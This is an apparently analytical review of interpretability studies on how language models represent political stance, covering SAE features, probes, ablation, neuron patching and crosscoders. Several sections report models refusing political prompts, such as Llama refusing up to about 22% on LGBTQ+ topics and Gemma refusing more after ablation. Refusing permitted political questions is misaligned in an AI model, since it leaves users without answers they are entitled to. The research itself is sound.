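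Feature 7612 has one of the ten largest coefficients, but its strongest examples hardly favour either party. Tam attributes this to how much its activation varies. Alternatively, it may correct for other features, since a regression coefficient measures what a feature adds once the others are taken into account. If heated tweets from both parties tend to activate Republican-leaning features such as 9036, the coefficient on 7612 could cancel the excess. A large coefficient therefore doesn't mean that a feature is very partisan by itself.

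### What a 30 to 0 split leaves open

If both parties tweeted equally often, 30 independent tweets would all come from the same party about once in 500 million tries, so a chance split of 30 to 0 would be surprising even in a dictionary of 32,768 features. The tweets may not be independent, though, since one member or one coordinated campaign could have supplied many of them. A feature can also have a real partisan association without involving a stance, because the parties differ in their topics, their style, the places they represent and the years in which they hold power.

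A feature's partisan split can also reflect where members come from, which is easy to overlook. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives an example from earlier work by Matt Taddy. Talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states, even though the parks are not an inherently partisan issue. A feature for national parks could therefore have a lopsided partisan split without representing any opinion about them.

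A study of speeches from the Congress of 2005–07 shows clear effects of style and period. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a whole passage, instead of on the activations of a model that writes text. Their dictionary had 4,096 features, with 32 active per passage. They selected the 20 features that best predicted party and had GPT-4o describe each one. A smaller model then judged whether each description fitted speeches not used in the selection, and 15 of the 20 descriptions predicted party. This tests the descriptions themselves on ordinary speeches, whereas Tam's descriptions are based on the thirty strongest examples.

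The strongest Republican marker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", followed by Senate committee hearings and the scheduling of votes. Republicans controlled the Senate at the time, and the majority party sets its schedule, so these features probably track which party controlled the Senate. George W. Bush was president, and the Democratic markers included criticism of his administration's handling of the Iraq war and mentions of the national debt or the debt limit. By 2021, with a Democrat in the White House, Republicans were making similar complaints about borrowing. In one of the tweets, Senator Mike Braun objects that an infrastructure bill would add $256 billion to the deficit.

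Members posted the tweets in Tam's data under Obama, Trump and Biden, so the party opposing the president changes within the data. A feature for attacks on the administration should fire mainly on Democrats' tweets while Trump was president and mainly on Republicans' tweets after January 2021. The thirty tweets that activate feature 9036 most strongly are all from Republicans, so it probably tracks something narrower, such as Biden himself or the vocabulary Republicans used against him. Its strongest examples may also just happen to come from the Biden years. A good test would be a Democratic tweet attacking Trump's immigration enforcement. If 9036 fires on it, the feature has more to do with opposing the administration than with the political right.

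Xu and colleagues extended the method of Movva and colleagues to deal with such problems, so that a researcher can look for differences within a topic, a period or a type of speech. In one test they sorted summaries of bills into two groups that differed in subject, and swapped the groups' distinguishing subjects in 2011. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the ordinary selection method scored 0.362 at recovering these planted differences, and a version that let a feature's effect change between periods scored 0.576. January 2021 would be an obvious place to divide the tweets.

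Such adjustments only help with differences that the researcher thinks to include, and they don't always remove those. When Xu and colleagues adjusted the congressional speeches for whether a passage discussed policy or only procedure, procedural features stayed on the list. Two new descriptions, one about border security and one about good economic news, replaced two earlier ones. Two experts rated the new descriptions somewhat more useful, with an average of 3.25 against 2.75 on a five-point scale, but so few ratings are weak evidence. The border security description fitted Republican speeches only 1.6 percentage points more often than Democratic ones.

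A feature's top examples can also make it look more partisan than it is. Movva and colleagues found that passages about illegal immigration were 15 percentage points more likely to be Republican than other passages. Since the data were about 52% Republican, roughly a third of the passages on illegal immigration must have come from Democrats. The top thirty examples of a feature for that topic could still all be Republican if Republicans discussed it at greater length or in stronger terms.

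Even a feature whose label describes a stance can be tracking only a topic. Movva and colleagues point out that an earlier study linked the phrase "oil companies" to Democrats without showing whether they were for or against the companies. Their method produced a clearer description, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". But if nearly every speech that dwells on oil companies is critical, a feature that tracks any discussion of the companies would get the same description. Checking whether the feature also activates on a speech defending oil companies would show whether it tracks the topic or the criticism. Tam's features need the same kind of check.

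The embedding study also limits what we can infer about Llama from party-linked features. The embedding model doesn't generate text or answer political questions, but an SAE trained on its embeddings still finds features that predict party. Such features show that the parties write differently and that the embeddings preserve the difference, but not that a model uses the difference to represent political sides.

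### Where the score of 0.169 comes from

In the second paper, Tam gave both versions of Llama the beginnings of 84 sentences. Some were about disputed issues ("Abortion access in America should be..."), and others were about history, science or everyday life ("The best way to cook a steak is..."). Tam projected each prompt's layer 18 activation onto the probe direction from the tweets, with positive scores on the Republican side.

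| Model | Lowest score | Average | Highest score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.5 | 0.101 | 1.253 | 0.235 |
| Instruct | −0.011 | 0.169 | 0.388 | 0.07 |

The base model often finished the sentence in a partisan voice, sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right. The Instruct model gave balanced answers, but almost all its scores were positive. To find out why, Tam split the score using the same decomposition that defines an SAE. With ŵ for the probe direction, the score of an activation x is

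x · ŵ = b · ŵ + Σᵢ aᵢ(dᵢ · ŵ) + ε · ŵ

Averaged over the 84 prompts, the three terms are:

| Term | Average | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder bias, b · ŵ | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features, Σᵢ aᵢ(dᵢ · ŵ) | 0.041 | 24% |
| Reconstruction error, ε · ŵ | 0.013 | 8% |

(The terms add up to 0.168 because of rounding.) None of the five policy features contributes anything, and Tam concludes that the positive score does not reflect political content.

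The feature term is a small difference between two larger sums. On a typical prompt, about 34 features push the score towards the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push it back by 0.191. The largest contributor is feature 32143, whose top tweets share numbered points, citations and a formal investigative tone. Its average activation is 1.2 and its alignment with the probe direction is 0.027, so it adds about 0.032. Tam correctly gives this as 79% of the net feature contribution of 0.041, but it is only about 14% of the 0.232 Republican total. The other active features could include political ones that Tam did not examine.

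The prompts are further evidence that feature 32143 tracks a register. It was the top contributor on 83 of the 84 prompts, which range from abortion to evolution and have no issue or stance in common. They do share the Instruct model's formal, structured way of answering. In the tweets, that style happened to be more common among Republicans, so the feature points slightly towards the Republican side of the probe. The exception was the steak prompt, even though the Instruct model also answered it with a numbered list. The feature may respond more to an official tone than to lists, or another feature may have contributed more on that prompt.

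The decoder bias of 0.114 is harder to explain. It is higher than the average position of the congressional tweets, to which Tam attributes it, because that average must lie between the Democratic mean of −0.086 and the Republican mean of 0.080. The bias need not equal the average, since an SAE learns its bias in training and features that fire on nearly every tweet can make up the difference. The mismatch could also arise if Tam centred the tweet scores but not the prompt scores.

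A more basic limit is that the split can't explain why the model's activations have a score of 0.169. That total depends only on the activations and the probe. A dictionary trained on recipes would have a different bias and different features, but its three terms would still add up to 0.169. The bias's large share therefore reflects how this dictionary divides up the score.

The probe's scale doesn't seem to carry over from tweets to prompts. If the tweet scores follow a bell curve, the prompts' average of 0.169 is higher than the scores of about four in five Republican tweets, which makes no sense for prompts that include questions about steak and evolution. The base model's highest score, 1.253 for a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is about 12 standard deviations above the Republican average. Tam cautions against reading the base model's scores as partisan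 because the probe was fitted to the Instruct model. The Instruct scores have a similar problem, since the probe was fitted only to tweets.

### The five silent features

None of the five policy features fired in the Instruct model on any of the 84 prompts. In the base model, Tam writes, they fired sporadically, with feature 9036 active on the Heritage Foundation prompt and feature 12677 on the six prompts already mentioned. Across all the prompts, the Instruct model used 244 features and the base model used 706. On an average prompt, the two models shared only 18 of their 64 active features. Tam's explanation is that alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and norms such as neutrality, leaves the partisan directions in place but disconnects them from what the model writes.

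The features can fire in the Instruct model, because the dictionary learned them from that model's activations on tweets, but they do not fire on these prompts. Alignment training might suppress them whenever a user raises a political subject, or the prompts may be too different from tweets to activate them.

Both models received the same 84 prompts, which gives some support to Tam's reading. A mismatch between prompts and tweets would make the features rare in both models but would not by itself make them rarer in one. Several of the base model's firings also make sense, such as an anti-Biden feature on the Heritage Foundation and a social justice feature on the ACLU.

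The difference between the models is very small, however. Five features and 84 prompts give 420 chances to fire. Tam names seven firings in the base model, but three were on breakfast, savings and cars, so on political prompts the base model had four firings and the other model had none. An average feature in this dictionary fires on about 0.2% of tweets. At that rate, 420 chances would produce fewer than one firing on average, so zero is unremarkable. The policy features may fire more often than average on political text, and their rates on the tweets would show how surprising the lack of firings is.

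Tam stresses that the features were "not attenuated" but at zero. TopK can hide this difference, because it sets a feature that ranks 65th on a prompt to zero, just like one that did not respond at all. Alignment training could have weakened the features only slightly, or the prompts could have activated other features more strongly. The values before the TopK cut would show whether the features responded.

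Unfinished sentences are also a poor match for features learned from complete tweets. By the last token of a tweet, its author has made the point, whereas "Abortion access in America should be..." ends before anyone has taken a side. One would therefore expect a feature for advocacy to be inactive there, even if it tracks a real stance.

The two models may also have received their prompts in different formats. Chat software usually wraps a user's message in a template that ends with the same tokens every time. Tam seems to have used one for the Instruct model, because it responds to "Medicare for All would" with a new sentence, "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform", while the base model continues the original sentence. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the same Instruct model continues unfinished sentences directly, although those examples come from steered runs.

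If there was a template and Tam measured the activation at its end, all 84 Instruct activations came from the same final token. That could explain much of the pattern without any disconnection, because the scores would fall in a narrower range, the prompts would share more features, and one feature could rank first almost every time. This is only an inference from the replies, but it is easy to test by giving both models the same text with and without the template.

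A better comparison would use complete partisan statements and also record feature activations while each model writes its answer. If the five features were active during the base model's partisan completions but not during the Instruct model's balanced ones, their inactivity would at least correlate with neutral output. That still wouldn't show that the features are disconnected, meaning that they have no effect on the text even when active. Only steering can test that, and Tam found that the Instruct model still gave balanced answers when steered with two of these features.

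## Features that change when the stance changes and the issue does not

A feature that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones may track stance, issue or style. To isolate stance, a researcher has to change only the position a text takes on an issue. Two studies from August 2025 come close to this. One compared SAE features on opposite answers to the same statements, and the other compared neurons in models trained to take opposite sides. The neuron study gives better evidence that stance can be partly separate from issue.

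### A two-by-two test

The smallest useful test takes two issues and two positions on each. This example uses invented activations for sentences about abortion rights and gun control. The US left generally supports both, so the "support" sentences are the left-wing ones.

| Sentence or contrast | Issue feature (abortion) | Stance feature (for abortion rights) | Ideology feature (left-wing) |
|---|---|---|---|
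| "I support abortion rights." | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| "I oppose abortion rights." | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| "I support gun control." | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| "I oppose gun control." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic contrast | 7.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Stance contrast | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |

Each contrast is a difference between two averages. With A and G for the activations on the abortion and gun sentences, + for support and − for opposition:

topic contrast = (A₊ + A₋)/2 − (G₊ + G₋)/2

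stance contrast = (A₊ + G₊)/2 − (A₋ + G₋)/2

The abortion feature has a large topic contrast and almost no stance contrast, and the left-wing feature has the reverse. The one-issue stance feature scores 3 on both, so its stance contrast is close to the left-wing feature's 4. Researchers have to compute the stance contrast separately for each issue to tell these two features apart. Moving from opposition to support raises the one-issue feature by 6 on abortion and 0 on guns, while it raises the left-wing feature by 4 on both.

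Comparing "I support abortion rights" with "I oppose gun control" would identify the wrong feature. The statements come from opposite political sides, but they also concern different issues, and the abortion feature differs most between them, by 8.

Comparisons with neutral text have the same weakness. *Qwen-Scope* describes a contrastive method for finding features, which compares examples that show some property with negative or neutral examples. The choice of comparison set matters a lot for politics, because comparing pro-choice arguments with recipes would mostly turn up abortion features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranks features by how much more often they fire on task prompts than on neutral ones, which would also favour issue features on a political task.

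Another flaw in the four sentences is that the left-wing position always contains the word "support", so a feature for approval, or just for that word, would look like an ideology feature. Adding a policy the left usually opposes, such as the death penalty, would help tell them apart, because a left-wing feature should fire on "I oppose the death penalty" but an approval feature should not.

Some sentences are harder still:

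| Case | Sentence | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reported speech | "The senator says that she supports gun control." | The stance is the senator's, and the writer may not share it |
| Negation | "I do not support gun control." | "Support" appears in a sentence against gun control |
| Party name | "As a Republican, I support abortion rights." | The party suggests one side and the stance is on the other |

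A feature that fires equally on the senator's sentence and on "I support gun control" tracks any stated position, regardless of who holds it. That might be fine for sorting news articles, but in a chat the feature could not distinguish the user's opinion from the model's.

With negation, the result depends on which token the researcher reads. *Look Before You Steer* takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, so a feature that fires on the word "support" would count as active on "I do not support gun control". By the last token, the model may have combined "not" with "support", so the activation there can reflect the negation. The party-name sentence is useful because it breaks the link between party and stance that is very common in ordinary text, so a feature that tracks the party will misidentify the stance.

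*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) gives some reason to expect many more issue features than stance features. It derives the SAE training objective from a topic model, a statistical model that explains each text as a mixture of themes, and concludes that SAE features are thematic components rather than directions for steering. The work concerns embeddings. A theme can also be partisan, since the names and phrases that pro-life writers favour tend to occur together and could form their own theme. But "I support abortion rights" and "I oppose abortion rights" differ by one word and share a theme.

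A serious version of the test would need many issues and many phrasings. It would also need fresh sentences for checking the features that pass, since a dictionary of 131,000 features will contain some that pass a short test by luck. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) introduces 450 policy questions that would suit this test. They cover the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and each has a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and answers, and US annotators checked all of them.

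### Opposite answers to the same statement

Kabir, Esterling and Dong compared SAE features on opposite answers to the same political statements in *Beyond the Surface* (August 2025, revised November 2025 and June 2026). They used the Instruct versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 1,000 statements that an earlier project had written to detect liberal views. They selected features using 874 of the statements and kept the other 126 for evaluation.

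Each statement has a liberal answer and an opposing one. For every feature j, they computed a difference in amplitude and a difference in frequency:

Δaⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢⱼ⁺ − aᵢⱼ⁻)

Δfⱼ = fⱼ⁺ − fⱼ⁻

Here aᵢⱼ⁺ is the feature's mean activation for the liberal answer to statement i, and aᵢⱼ⁻ is its mean activation for the opposing answer. The frequencies fⱼ⁺ and fⱼ⁻ are the shares of liberal and opposing answers on which the feature fires. A feature that fires on every answer, with a mean activation of 8 for liberal answers and 7 for opposing ones, has an amplitude difference of 1 and a frequency difference of 0. The procedure comes from Steering Target Atoms, a method that *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) introduced.

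Both answers belong to the same statement, so a feature that tracks only the issue should cancel out. This is the stance contrast from the two-by-two test, averaged over many issues. The average doesn't show whether a feature responds to one issue or to all of them, and it depends on how common each issue is. Social welfare and poverty make up 29.9% of the statements, abortion 3.7% and gun control 0.5%. A feature with a stance contrast of 6 on abortion and 0 elsewhere would average about 0.2, while one with the same contrast only on welfare would average about 1.8.

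Kabir and colleagues also used a very low threshold, counting any feature with a difference above zero. This gave 334 features by amplitude and 368 by frequency for Gemma, and 167 and 157 for Llama. The invented abortion feature, with its stance contrast of 0.5, would pass. Each answer is a choice between two options, so a feature for agreement, or for the label of one option, could also pass if the liberal answers were not spread evenly between the options.

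They then used Arad and colleagues' output score to narrow the candidates to 71 features for Gemma and 16 for Llama. To compute the score, they steered each feature while the model read "In my opinion," and measured how much the probability of a top-ranked token changed, adjusting for its rank. The score measures how strongly a feature affects the text, whether or not the effect is political, so a feature that made the model continue with "honestly" could score well.

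Kabir and colleagues do not give the cutoff that produced the 71 and 16, so it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the models. *Look Before You Steer*, which also selects by contrast and then by effect on the output, keeps the top 300 features and discards any that change the output probabilities by less than 0.01 in total. The highest output score in Kabir and colleagues' results was 0.88 for Gemma and 0.25 for Llama, which they interpret as a sign that Gemma has a few extremely good features. But the average was higher for Llama, at 0.018 against 0.0024, and a single feature must account for more than half of Gemma's total.

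Neither list is likely to be complete. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to choose features for steering. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a linear probe tend to steer about equally well, so the selection could have missed features similar to the 71 Gemma features.

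### The 7.3-fold difference in feature counts

The best-known number in *Beyond the Surface* is the abstract's claim that Gemma activates about 7.3 times more "distinct political features" than Llama. It comes from a separate count, in which Kabir and colleagues ran the 126 evaluation statements through both models and recorded every feature that fired on at least one statement, excluding those that fired on the start-of-text marker. They found 18,458 features for Gemma and 4,412 for Llama, a ratio of about 4.2. The 7.3 figure is the ratio for the average statement.

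The count includes every feature that fires on any word of a statement, including non-political ones such as features for commas, questions or the word "should". The Gemma total is about 14% of the whole dictionary, and it is unlikely that so much of a general-purpose dictionary concerns politics.

The gap between the two ratios supports the same conclusion. If 7.3 is a ratio of averages, the typical active Gemma feature fired on about 1.7 times as many statements as the typical active Llama feature. Features that fire on statements about welfare, abortion and taxes alike are more likely to respond to something general, such as the question format, than to any one issue.

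Differences between the dictionaries could explain much of the ratio. For a 20-token statement, a dictionary that allows 50 active features per token can activate at most 1,000 features, and one that allows 150 can activate up to 3,000. The second count could be three times as high even if both models had identical knowledge of politics.

The two dictionaries use different sparsity rules. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) used a modified form of TopK in *Llama Scope*, while *Gemma Scope* uses JumpReLU, which does not fix the number of active features. Lieberum and colleagues also released several versions of each *Gemma Scope* dictionary at different sparsity levels. The identifier in *Beyond the Surface*, 20-gemmascope-res-131k, does not show which version the researchers used.

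The dictionaries may also differ in how well they fit their models. The Llama features come from a base-model dictionary, although the experiment used the Instruct model. *Gemma Scope* has layer 20 dictionaries for both versions of Gemma 2 9B, so if the experiment used an Instruct one, only Gemma had a matching dictionary. This might not matter much, since Lieberum and colleagues found that using base-model dictionaries to reconstruct the Instruct model's activations increases its prediction loss only slightly more than using Instruct dictionaries does.

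Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs depend heavily on their training data, but reply that both dictionaries have 131,000 features and were trained on comparable non-chat text. They say this text was a version of the Pile, a public collection, for *Gemma Scope* and SlimPajama for *Llama Scope*. They are right about size, but that does not address sparsity. They also seem to be mistaken about the Pile, because Lieberum and colleagues trained *Gemma Scope* on text like that used to pre-train the first Gemma model and describe the Pile, which they used for some evaluations, as a different dataset.

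A simple control would be to run 126 statements about cooking or geology through both models. If Gemma still activated about seven times as many features per statement, the ratio would not be specific to political content.

### Descriptions that name the topic

Kabir and colleagues also argue that Gemma's features are better in quality. They gave GPT-4o mini Neuronpedia's descriptions of the features with a positive difference and ran two tests. In one, it had to identify a statement's topic from the descriptions alone, and it could not assign a topic in 39% of cases for Gemma and 69% for Llama. In the other, it rated from 1 to 5 how well the descriptions fitted together as a theme. Gemma's features scored higher, while Llama's ratings clustered around 2.

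The researchers chose features that responded differently to liberal and opposing answers on the same issue, but scored the features' descriptions on how well they identified the issue, so these tests don't measure stance. A perfect left-wing feature would pass the selection but fail the topic test, because its description, "left-wing views", fits abortion, taxes and guns equally well. An abortion feature that fired very slightly more on liberal answers would pass both.

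Gemma's selected features may track stances on single issues, or they may track the issues themselves and have passed because the threshold was low. Either would explain its better result. A test of stance would show GPT-4o mini the descriptions and ask which of the two answers the model had processed.

The topic results are also less clear than the paper suggests. When GPT-4o mini assigned a topic, it was right in 149 of 212 cases (70%) for Gemma and 13 of 20 (65%) for Llama. The models therefore differ mainly in how often GPT-4o mini assigned a topic from the descriptions, although all 13 of Llama's correct cases were about social welfare. The paper lists 34 military cases among Gemma's successes, but in its results table, GPT-4o mini assigned those 34 to social welfare and only 8 to the military.

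It is also unclear what counts as a case. Military spending accounts for about 10 of the 1,000 statements, yet the Gemma results contain 42 military cases. The prompt also included the statement itself, with an instruction to GPT-4o mini to ignore everything except the descriptions. Seeing the statement could have raised the scores for both models, though the many failures suggest that GPT-4o mini mostly followed the instruction.

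### Ablating 71 features

Ablation is the study's only test of what the selected features do together. Kabir and colleagues set all 71 features selected for Gemma to zero and asked the model to respond to the political statements with arguments attached. Gemma had almost never refused before the ablation, but afterward it refused more often on most topics, up to about 17% of the time.

They conclude that a model can refuse because it lacks the features it needs to reason about a political position, which they call a capability deficit. They attribute Llama's frequent refusals to answer as a conservative more to this deficit than to safety training. They also cite their steering experiments, in which Gemma moved towards conservative answers while Llama mostly refused more.

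A simpler explanation for the ablation result is that removing the features damaged the model more generally. The 71 features were strong candidates partly because they had large effects on the text that follows "In my opinion,", so removing them together could disrupt many kinds of answer. The refusal rate could include these disrupted answers because it counts every response without a usable answer. Kabir and colleagues say that the ablated model sometimes failed to follow instructions, though less often than it gave generic safety-style replies, and that these failures may reflect a loss of some capability.

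They do not report ablating 71 other features as a control. A fair control would use features that match the political ones in how often and how strongly they fire and in how much they affect the output, because most of 71 randomly chosen features would be inactive on any given statement. If ablating the matched features raised refusals just as much, the political content of the original 71 would not explain the effect. Testing the ablated model on non-political questions, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, would show whether the damage was limited to politics.

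The selection kept features that fired more on liberal answers, so if they encode a liberal stance, removing them should make the answers more conservative. But the main reported result is a rise in refusals, which is more consistent with the model losing its ability to answer than with it losing a liberal lean. The per-topic numbers are also rough. Gun control has only about five statements in the whole dataset, so one or two refusals change its result a lot.

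Even if ablation showed that missing features cause refusals in Gemma, Llama's refusals could have another cause. Llama refused most often on LGBTQ+ rights, at about 22%, and on traditional values and gender roles. Safety training could easily produce that pattern, since a model that has learned to avoid offensive statements would be most cautious on those topics.

Tam's probe results also suggest that Llama 3.1 8B contains plenty of political information. Recognising a party's tweets is a different skill from arguing for its positions, but the base model's partisan completions show that it could do some of the arguing too. This makes it more likely that later training changed what Llama would write.

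Kabir and colleagues changed their account of how features relate to steering between versions of their paper. In the August 2025 abstract, they linked lower steerability to more distinct and abstract ideological features, and took resistance to steering as a sign of a more entrenched ideology. In the later versions, Gemma is more steerable and has more features, and they interpret Llama's resistance as a sign that it has too few. They now define "ideological depth" as the combination of steerability and feature richness. The 7.3-fold ratio appears in both accounts, so it did not establish whether models with more features are easier or harder to steer. Comparing two models cannot establish this either, because they also differ in their training data, safety training and dictionaries.

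### Political neurons in fine-tuned models

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for stance in the model's own neurons rather than in sparse autoencoder features. They studied neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately. Their starting point was that training a model to take right-wing positions on one topic, such as race, also moves its answers to the right on others, such as the economy.

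They used about 6,000 questions on six topics (crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science), each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For each topic they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. They did this with two sizes of Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B) and two Llama models, the 3B version of Llama 3.2 and the 8B version of Llama 3.1. Both copies then read the same text, and each neuron received a score for how much its activation differed between them:

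S = √[ Σ (a_right − a_left)² / number of tokens ]

The advantage of this design over comparing opposite sentences is that the issue, the wording and any party names are identical for both copies, so a difference in activation can only come from the fine-tuning. However, the copies may have learned more than stance. In an example about race and criminal justice, the left-leaning answer is a flat statement that the system treats black people less fairly, while the right-leaning one opens with a concession and includes a warning against generalising. If that difference is common in the data, some of the neurons could track cautious wording rather than stance.

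For each topic, Zhang and colleagues kept the neurons with the highest scores, about 5% of the total. They called a neuron general if it was kept for all six topics, and topic-specific if it was kept for a topic but not for all six. General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons, and topic-specific ones about 0.65%.

The two figures add up to 5% because of the threshold, so they don't show that political stance occupies 5% of a model. The overlap between topics is more informative, because about 87% of the neurons selected for one topic were also selected for the other five. Six independent selections of 5% would have almost no neurons in common.

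That overlap could arise because neurons with large, variable activations would tend to differ between any two fine-tuned copies, whatever the copies had learned. The score doesn't correct for this. Fine-tuning two copies to write about gardening in different styles would show whether many of the same neurons rank highest. Squaring the difference also removes its sign, so a neuron that is higher in the right-leaning copy on race and lower in it on the economy would still count as general. A left-right ideology feature should move the same way on both topics. The topic-specific group is also loosely defined, because it includes neurons that appear on five of the six lists.

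Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test what the neurons do. For each question, they recorded the selected neurons' activations in a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted them into the original model as it wrote its answer, leaving its other neurons alone. GPT-4o mini classified each answer as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1). Before patching, average scores for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from −0.21 on science to −0.78 on race and the economy.

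Patching the general neurons moved answers to the right across topics, while patching the topic-specific neurons moved answers a lot on the matching topic and only a little on others. This pattern held in all four models and is consistent with stance having both a shared part and a part tied to each issue.

The patching experiments did not include random neurons as a control. The researchers patched the neurons that differed most between the right-leaning and left-leaning copies, so it is not very surprising that transplanting them carries over some right-leaning behaviour. They also prompted the models for a response "reflecting a leaning perspective" without specifying a side, so the scores may exaggerate how partisan the models' ordinary answers would be.

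A further experiment did include a random control. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on right-leaning answers again, but kept the general neurons' output weights fixed. They then measured how far the average stance moved on the five topics outside the training data, using the root mean square of the changes. On this measure 0 means no spillover. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
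|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 |

Freezing the general neurons reduced the spillover on every topic in all four models. Freezing random neurons did not reduce it for Llama 3.1 8B, though the race result suggests that separate runs can differ by as much as 0.2. Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20.6% for this model, which matches the absolute drop from about 0.63 to 0.42. The proportional reduction is about a third.

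The models' answers on the training topic still moved to the right by about as much as before. This is the strongest evidence here that a model's stance on one issue can change partly independently of its general lean. But about two thirds of the spillover to other topics remained, so the other neurons could still spread a shift from one topic to another.

An SAE would not necessarily have separate features for the two parts. A general lean spread over 4% of a model's neurons might appear in a dictionary as one ideology feature, as hundreds of one-issue features that tend to change together, or partly in the reconstruction error.

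The choice of layer could also affect which features a dictionary contains. Zhang and colleagues found most of the political neurons in the topmost layers. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses dense vectors, reports that activations for left-leaning and right-leaning text almost overlap in early layers and move apart in later ones. Kabir and colleagues used dictionaries from middle layers (14 of 32 in Llama and 20 of 42 in Gemma) because steering worked best there. A feature that combines positions on several issues might appear only in later layers, so a two-by-two test on a single middle layer could miss it.

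## Political features found in one model but not another

Kabir and colleagues used a separate dictionary for each model, so they could count Gemma's and Llama's features but not match them. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, makes matching possible. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) modified the design to look for features that only one model has. They found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B that moves answers towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that makes the model assert American superiority. Both features change the stance of the output, but they also introduce a topic.

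### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Two models, A and B, read the same text. Each feature has one activation, computed from both models, and two decoder directions, one for each model:

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · xᴬ + eᵢᴮ · xᴮ + tᵢ)

x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢᴬ

x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢᴮ

The training objective adds the two reconstruction errors and penalizes each feature for the length of both directions:

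‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

After training, the lengths of a feature's two vectors, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, show which model the feature belongs to. The ratio ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) is about 0.5 for a shared feature, close to 1 for a feature found only in model A, and close to 0 for one found only in model B. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, they found between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model, out of 1 million in total. Most of these exclusive features were hard to interpret.

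Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain why features found in only one model tend to fire on unrelated kinds of text. The dictionary has room for a limited number of features, and a shared feature reduces the training loss more. For example, if a feature reduces the error by 5 in each model that uses it, at a penalty of 2 per model, the net reduction is 6 when both models use it and 3 when only one does. When there are more concepts than the dictionary can hold, training therefore favours shared features. A feature used by one model has to fire more often to make up the difference, so it tends to cover several unrelated topics. In a comparison of two smaller Claude-like models, the exclusive features fired about ten times as often as the shared ones.

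Jiralerspong and Bricken removed the competition with a dedicated feature crosscoder, which has one set of features for model A, another for model B and a third shared by both. The objective is still the sum of the two reconstruction errors, but x̂ᴬ can use only A's features and the shared ones, and x̂ᴮ can use only B's features and the shared ones. A cap averaging 200 active features per token replaces the length penalty. On synthetic data with known concepts, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives.

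Models from different families also split text into different tokens. One may have a single token for "1989" while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers matched the shortest runs of tokens that covered the same text in both models and used the activation at the last token of each run.

### The features in Qwen and Llama

The main comparison used the models' middle layers and 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. Of the 131,072 features, the researchers reserved about 5%, or 6,553, for each model. Claude Opus 4.1 labelled the features and flagged those related to potentially harmful content, which left 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most of these concerned violence, hacking, sexual content and similar subjects.

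Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find ideological features because of earlier work on Chinese models, and the prompt used to flag features asked about harms such as censorship and discrimination, so the search for political features was not neutral. A feature for supporting lower taxes would probably not have counted as harmful. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether Qwen and Llama differ on ordinary left-right issues.

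The table shows the main political features from this run. The last column counts how many of five training runs produced each one.

| Feature | Model | Label, shortened | Effect of steering | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | Qwen | Human rights, dissent and persecution in China | Clear in both directions | 5 |
| Debt-trap diplomacy | Qwen | Concerns about Chinese loans to developing countries | Clear when turned up | 3 |
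| Hong Kong | Qwen | Hong Kong's political status and freedoms | Clear when turned up | 2 |
| Taiwan | Qwen | Relations between Taiwan and China | Clear when turned up | 2 |
| Falun Gong | Qwen | Persecution of Falun Gong, and objectivist philosophy | Not consistent | 1 |
| Covid-19 origins | Qwen | Debates about where the virus came from | Not clear | 1 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Claims about nations, especially the US | Clear when turned up | 4 |
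| Native Americans | Llama | Indigenous peoples and colonial conflicts | Not consistent | 1 |
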